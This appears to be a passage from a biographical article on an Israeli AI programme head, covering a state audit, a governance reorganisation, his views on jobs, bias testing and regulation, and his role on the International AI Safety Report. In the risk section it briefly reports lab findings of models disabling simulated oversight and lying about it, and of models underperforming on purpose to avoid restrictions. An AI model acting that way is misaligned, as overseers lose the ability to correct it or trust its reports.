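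The money is NIS 35,000 per expert, enough to help with recruitment and moving but not to pay a salary for long. Meeting the schemes' target would add about 67 people a year, roughly a fifth of the number who already join from Israeli universities. According to Calcalist, only 41 per cent of companies were open to hiring from abroad, and 27 per cent reported obstacles such as security clearance and cultural fit. No count of arrivals has been found, and the three years are not yet over.

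### The audit and the Knesset hearing

The Knesset's State Control Committee had called the December 2024 hearing to discuss a special report on AI that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, had published the month before. Daniel Jacobs, who heads the Comptroller's audits of digital technology, presented the findings. Israel had no approved national AI strategy and no government body in overall charge. The programme had committed just 40 per cent of its first-phase budget by the end of 2023, and many of the projects under contract had not been carried out.

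Katzir thanked the auditors but rejected much of what they had written. He said the programme had a budget, a central office and targets, and was about to meet all its targets for the third year. He did not claim that everything was going well, but he disputed that the programme lacked a plan, strategy or follow-up.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, since Katzir had a funded programme and the auditors were looking for a government-approved strategy covering all ministries. The innovation ministry had told the auditors in October that it was working on one, and its chief of staff told the hearing that a draft was with the partner bodies. The Authority published its plan in April 2025, reporting "impressive achievements" but also saying that ministries had to do much more to prepare education, health, transport and other services for AI. The auditors had therefore identified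 a real gap, although work had gone ahead without an approved strategy.

Katzir's defence of the spending was weaker. He said the auditors had counted wrongly, because nobody pays for large infrastructure in cash on the day of signing. If the programme had done that, he added, the committee would rightly have scolded him for giving up control over its suppliers. Holding back payment is sensible, but it does not explain the 40 per cent, because Jacobs had counted contracts, including those for work still to be done. The programme had signed contracts for NIS 220 million out of NIS 550 million by the date the first phase was due to end.

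Katzir had a stronger case on the size of the budget. Jacobs had compared the NIS 1 billion with the 10 billion proposed by an expert initiative that began in 2018 and the 5 billion proposed by a TELEM committee. When Lieberman said that the previous government had approved the 5 billion, Katzir replied that no government ever had, and Lieberman conceded that the previous one had run out of time. Yoav Zaks of the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, also called the comparison unfair and thought it a miracle that Israel had found even a billion. Still, both groups of experts had believed the country needed several times more than it got.

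They also disagreed about Israel's standing. Jacobs pointed to its fall from fifth to ninth in the Tortoise index, a widely cited ranking of countries' AI capacity. Katzir preferred measures of industry, and placed Israel third or fourth for the number of generative AI companies and the investment in them. Both could be right, because a country can have excellent companies and a slow government. The auditors' main concern was the government. Israel had fallen from 20th to 30th on a separate index of how ready governments are for AI.

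The most lasting criticism was that responsibility was fragmented. The committee's chair, Mickey Levy, complained that no one was bringing the work together, and Lieberman said he got lost trying to understand who answered to whom. Katzir replied that his office brought together the work of eight bodies. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the innovation minister who had been given the lead in 2021, valued TELEM but thought this was not enough. She argued that AI raised questions of regulation, education and energy that went beyond cooperation between professional bodies, and that a minister had to lead.

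Levy said he could not judge between such different accounts. He told the auditors and officials to meet and return with a joint paper, but none has appeared.

### Authority moves to the Prime Minister's Office

In 2025 a committee under Yaakov Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, concluded that Israel was badly placed to speed up its work on AI and far behind the major countries. On 25 September the government set up the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, reversing a 2021 decision that had given the innovation minister the lead. Erez Askal became its head in October. According to CTech, the Directorate received NIS 120 million, mostly for 2026, and 20 posts.

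Its tasks overlapped with much of the work of Katzir's programme. The Jerusalem Post listed them as a national plan, advice to ministries on regulation, international cooperation, and new infrastructure for energy, research and supercomputing. A body that answers directly to the prime minister may find it easier to get ministries to work together, which Katzir had described as difficult. But Lieberman had warned at the hearing that the Prime Minister's Office took on responsibilities it didn't have the attention to manage. The newspaper also saw a risk of conflict with the national cyber directorate, which had spent years disputing responsibilities with the security service.

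The Israel Innovation Authority adapted to the new arrangement in its draft strategy of April 2026, describing TELEM as having led the government's work until then and promising to cooperate closely with the Directorate. The Authority's own plans now centred on high-tech companies. It argued that Israel should compete where skill and speed matter more than size, rather than copy the United States and China in building large models. Its goals for the next five years included more than ten new AI companies, each worth over a billion dollars.

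The draft also contains the best evidence in the programme's favour. Israel rose from 47th in 2023 to 32nd in 2024 and 14th in 2025 on the part of the Tortoise index that rates government strategy. The Authority credited the state's actions, including work through TELEM. Israel's overall position recovered from ninth to seventh. The better strategy score suggests that the government had dealt with part of the auditors' complaint, but it does not measure how much computing researchers received or how many experts arrived.

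The 2026 programme won approval in June and started in August. On 19 August the Authority announced Assaf Horowitz as its vice president for AI. Horowitz's title differs from any recorded for Katzir, and the Authority did not say in the announcement whether the new post replaces Katzir's.

It is unclear whether Katzir still runs the national AI programme. The last dated source for his title is the Authority's December 2024 statement on foreign experts. Calcalist's undated article on the shortage of experts must be later, because it says the recruitment schemes started in early 2025, and it still describes him as head of the programme for AI infrastructure. No announcement of his departure has surfaced, nor has any source from 2026 confirming that he is still in office.

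## Views on AI risk and regulation, and the International AI Safety Report

Katzir discussed the dangers of AI in three interviews while he ran the national programme. The first, ISRAEL21c's *AI is humanity’s best hope and worst fear, says top AI policymaker*, dates from about February 2024. The second was with Karish-Hazony that April, and the third was a podcast, probably recorded in early 2025, that Ynetnews wrote up. His views hardly changed. He called technology neutral, expected AI to transform most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and worried more about privacy, bias and unexplained decisions than about machines escaping control.

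In the same years, he helped negotiate an international treaty on AI and became Israel's nominee on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. The latest edition reviews the research on several of the questions he has taken positions on, which makes it a useful check on his views.

### Neutral technology and machine takeover

Katzir usually compared AI to the internet. He estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of internet traffic serves pornography, trafficking and other harmful purposes, yet hardly anyone would want to live without it. He gave no source for the figure, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argued that people decide what a technology is for, and that one with many bad uses can still be well worth having.

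Katzir told Karish-Hazony that he did not think machines would take over the world, and called the worry a primal fear of technology. But he did not expect progress to slow, and predicted a breathtaking advance every six to twelve months. In the February interview, he said that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can learn and do everything people can, was still far off, but that he expected to see it "in our lifetime".

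Katzir explained his confidence by saying that earlier technologies had not destroyed the world and that people usually behave sensibly as a group, even when individuals do stupid things. Neither reason is strong. If a technology had destroyed the world, nobody would be here to cite it, so the fact that none has proves less than it seems to. A group's good sense is little protection if a few people can do enormous damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

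The idea that technology is neutral also doesn't account for systems that do things nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one its designers intended. Researchers call this misalignment, and it resembles the bias that Katzir himself worried about, because a career-advice system trained on past employment can also learn a pattern its designers didn't want.

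In the 2026 edition, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that are able to undermine control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm. There is some laboratory evidence on the ability and the tendency. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about this. Some models also score lower on tests of ability when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

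Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, mainly because they failed at long tasks and could not reliably keep themselves running. But the edition covered only research published before December 2025. The length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and agents have become considerably more capable since then, so this conclusion is the part of the edition most likely to be out of date.

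Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Katzir's doubts are therefore within the range of expert opinion, but he supported them with analogies and did not discuss any of the three conditions. In his research, by contrast, he ran experiments to support his argument that others had exaggerated a security threat.

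### Jobs

Katzir said that some professions would disappear and others would emerge, but that no technological revolution had ever caused large waves of lasting unemployment. Karish-Hazony raised Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's fear of a society in which a few people create most of the value and many are not needed. Katzir agreed that some people would struggle. He called them the "desert generation", after the Israelites who left Egypt but died before reaching the promised land, and said society had a duty to help them.

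His best example was pathologists, who examine biopsies under a microscope. AI could handle the clear cases and pass the difficult ones to a human expert, letting laboratories analyse ten or even a hundred times as many samples. Pathologists are already in severely short supply, and Katzir concluded that their work would change but their number need not fall.

That depends on demand. If AI settled nine out of ten biopsies, doctors would have to order ten times as many to keep pathologists equally busy, or fewer if the remaining cases took longer. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that automating the easier tasks in a job tends to raise wages but reduce employment, because the job then requires more skill, while automating the expert tasks tends to do the opposite. A shortage could offset the effect in pathology for some years, but few professions have such a large backlog.

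Katzir told the podcast, "I don't think that machines are going to ever replace us." The evidence so far supports him on overall employment but counts against him on young workers. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022, while that of older workers had held steady or grown. Katzir has also said that AI would soon be able to replace junior staff. The two statements are compatible if by "us" he meant people in general, but some graduates could still struggle to find a first job.

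Katzir also made the history of automation sound more comforting than it is. Past automation caused serious hardship for the workers it displaced, though many workers later saw strong gains in real wages. He expected most professionals to need retraining, but studies of retraining have found mixed results. Economists disagree most about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If it does, past automation is a poor guide, because it always left plenty of work that only humans could do.

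By June 2026 the expected scale of change in Israel had grown. *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*, in The Jerusalem Post, headlined the policies prepared under Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate, with four million people preparing to change jobs, which would be most of the Israeli workforce. This is consistent with Katzir's prediction that the way nearly everyone works would change, and people who change jobs are not necessarily unemployed. But it makes his "desert generation" look much less like a small group that the state can help case by case.

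### A test for bias

Katzir was more specific about bias. He imagined a system that learns from twenty years of employment records and advises Israelis on their careers. Most Israeli teachers are women and 66 per cent of high-tech workers are men, so the system would tend to steer women towards teaching and men towards technology, without anyone intending it. He added that people tend to accept a computer's recommendations, and that a computer can make a thousand decisions in a second, while a person may make one in an hour. An existing bias could therefore spread quickly and become stronger. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that people trust AI output without enough scrutiny, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

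He proposed a two-step test. Before launch, the developer enters the same résumé twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and checks whether the recommendation changes. Six months after launch, the developer checks the recommendations given to real users, perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 of them, for differences between men and women.

The first step isolates the effect of stated gender, because everything else is identical, but it misses indirect clues. A system that is not told the user's gender will pass automatically, but may still infer it from a period of maternity leave or a particular school and adjust its advice. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so the developer would have to repeat each comparison many times to separate a real difference from chance.

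The second step can catch what the first misses, but it needs many users. Suppose the system recommends high-tech to 30 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women. An unbiased system would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six with 500 men and 500 women, but about one time in 600 with 2,500 of each. Katzir's larger samples are therefore much more informative than his smaller ones.

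Even a clear gap does not prove unfairness, since the men and women who use the system may have different qualifications or want different things. Somebody has to decide which differences are justified. Katzir said he didn't want to remove every bias, because sending men for uterine cancer screening in the name of equality would waste public money. The delay is also a problem, since thousands of people may already have acted on biased advice by the end of the six months.

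The test is still good because it turns a general worry into something a ministry can check. It was part of a wider approach that Katzir had begun to apply in government. In spring 2024, his programme asked ministries that wanted to use AI to assess the risks and explain how they would manage them.

### Regulation by sector or by a single law

Katzir thought the burden of regulation should depend on the risk. A music service that picks the wrong song does no real harm, whereas bias in the analysis of a biopsy could be dangerous. He said that most governments accepted this principle but disagreed about how to apply it. He described the European Union (EU) as wanting one law to cover every use of AI, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and sorting the rest into high and low risk. Israel, the United States, Britain and Canada, he said, preferred to let regulators who know each field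 judge uses of AI in context.

He illustrated this with two medicines that might each cause deafness. A regulator would almost certainly reject one that treated nail fungus, but many patients would want to try one that treated an aggressive and otherwise incurable cancer. Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the setting, so a rule based only on the risk will often lead to the wrong decision.

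The example supports judging risks in context, but it does not support going without a broad law. Medicines regulators usually work under a general law that requires approval for every new drug before sale, and they then weigh each drug's benefits and risks. A broad AI law could work in a similar way. Katzir's music example is also not a valid objection to the EU's AI Act, which puts few or no duties on low-risk uses. The disagreement is narrower than he suggested. The EU sets many of the risk categories in advance, while Israel leaves more of the decision to individual regulators.

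Katzir also argued that AI had not created a "legal vacuum". Impersonating someone to sell their house is already illegal, as is exposing a private database, whether or not the offender uses AI. He thought that regulators mostly needed to interpret existing laws, and doubted that Israel needed new primary legislation. This approach works well for deliberate crimes with an obvious victim, but less well for his own career-advice system. A law against discrimination by employers may not cover a system that advises a woman to become a teacher, since nobody has refused her a job. She would also probably never learn that a man with her résumé received different advice.

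Galit Wellner, who advises a forum on AI regulation at Israel's innovation ministry, made this objection more generally. In Calcalist's *The state is responsible for protecting citizens from AI*, she argued that people have almost no tools for proving that AI has harmed them, so the state must protect them through regulation. Laws that apply only after harm occurs will rarely help victims who cannot prove it. Duties to test a system before release and to keep records do not depend on victims noticing the harm.

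General-purpose models strengthen the case for a broad law. A doctor, a bank and a school may all use the same model, but each of their regulators sees only one of those uses, and there might be no regulator among them with the authority to inspect how the developer trained or tested the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also have reasons to withhold this information, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. A health regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool works on patients, but it would struggle to find a fault that affects every product built on the same model.

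A central regulator would face the same unreliable tests and know less about medicine, banking or schools. It would make more sense to keep the best part of Katzir's argument, that sector regulators should judge particular uses, and fill the gap he left by having one body set duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

The EU has moved some way in this direction. The law firm White & Case calls the EU's AI Act the first comprehensive framework of its kind. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Israel's sector-based approach does not exempt its companies from those rules. The lawyer Vered Zlaikha warned in Calcalist's *Vered Zlaikha on challenges, risk management, and regulation* that the Act may cover Israeli companies and that investors should take it into account. Lighter regulation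 at home may bring exporters only limited relief.

Katzir told the podcast that Israel had found a good balance between protecting citizens and using data. His employer took a similar view. Dror Bin, the Authority's chief executive, told a 2025 conference that regulation was slowing AI down in many places, according to JNS's *Israel needs to remain in the forefront of the AI race*. The programme's April 2025 plan called the approach "responsible innovation". It proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and promised to protect basic rights and keep Israeli rules compatible with those abroad.

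The approach has largely continued since authority moved to the Prime Minister's Office. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026 that Askal's Directorate wants rules that create order without stifling innovation. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) gives the state a larger role, arguing that market forces alone are not enough and that the government must act on regulation as well as infrastructure and skills.

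### The Council of Europe convention

Katzir also defended this approach abroad. For about two years he was part of Israel's team in the Council of Europe's talks on a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Israel took part although it is not a member. In April 2024 Katzir told Karish-Hazony that he had just returned from a round of talks with representatives of some fifty countries. He said the Europeans believed in legislation, while others wanted to start from existing law and fix gaps as they appeared.

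He called Israel a dominant player and said that whole paragraphs of the draft came from its work. His main example was what he called the right to innovation, "an extremely Israeli position". He argued that governments must protect citizens but also leave room for experiments, because without experiments the benefits of AI will certainly not arrive, while some of the harms may come anyway. The argument is sound, since a country that bans its own experiments still has to deal with AI from elsewhere, but it does not show how much protection to give up for how much innovation.

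The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, and Israel signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. The final text contains no right to innovation, but its article on "safe innovation" calls on countries to enable controlled environments for developing and testing AI under the supervision of their authorities. These are close to the sandboxes Katzir had asked for, though the convention only encourages them. It also lets countries "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can rely on them. Both points suit Israel's position. However, Katzir did not identify the paragraphs Israel had supplied, and the United States and Britain wanted similar flexibility, so the text alone cannot confirm his account of Israel's influence.

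### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where participating countries agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and the British government provides much of the administrative support. The report summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

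The British government's statement of principles, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the power to appoint the writers and the final decision on scope and wording. Governments would nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which would meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat would then seek agreement among the members, and the chair would decide any remaining disputes. Members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

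Katzir has been Israel's nominee to the report's panel from the start. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, both list him. For both editions, 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated members, and the OECD also nominated one for the full edition.

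The contributor page of the February 2026 edition lists the countries that nominated panel members, including Israel, but not the members' names. Katzir is named in the edition's recommended citation, along with other panel members. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating countries. The United States, which had a nominee in the earlier editions, is not on the list.

The British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, describes Katzir as head of the national plan for AI infrastructure at the Authority. This is the latest dated record of his title, from about seven months after the Authority's statement on foreign experts. The 2026 citation gives no job titles, so it does not show whether he still held that post.

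The 2026 edition states that the panel gave "technical feedback only", so membership does not imply endorsement. Its disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser or supporting government. The writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they saw fit. Katzir was not the only Israeli involved. *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), from Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation, thanks the lawyer Amit Ashkenazi for a contribution on the centre's behalf.

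The International AI Safety Report has moved away from Katzir's main concerns. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias and privacy. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI and left both subjects largely to other bodies. They kept loss of control, the danger that Katzir had played down. The published editions do not record his view of the change.

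Katzir also belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which lists him as a government member from the Israel Innovation Authority but does not describe his contribution. Members of the safety report's panel are supposed to share and promote its findings in their own countries. No public comment by Katzir on any edition was found, and all three of his interviews predate the 2026 edition, so it is unknown whether its evidence has changed his mind.
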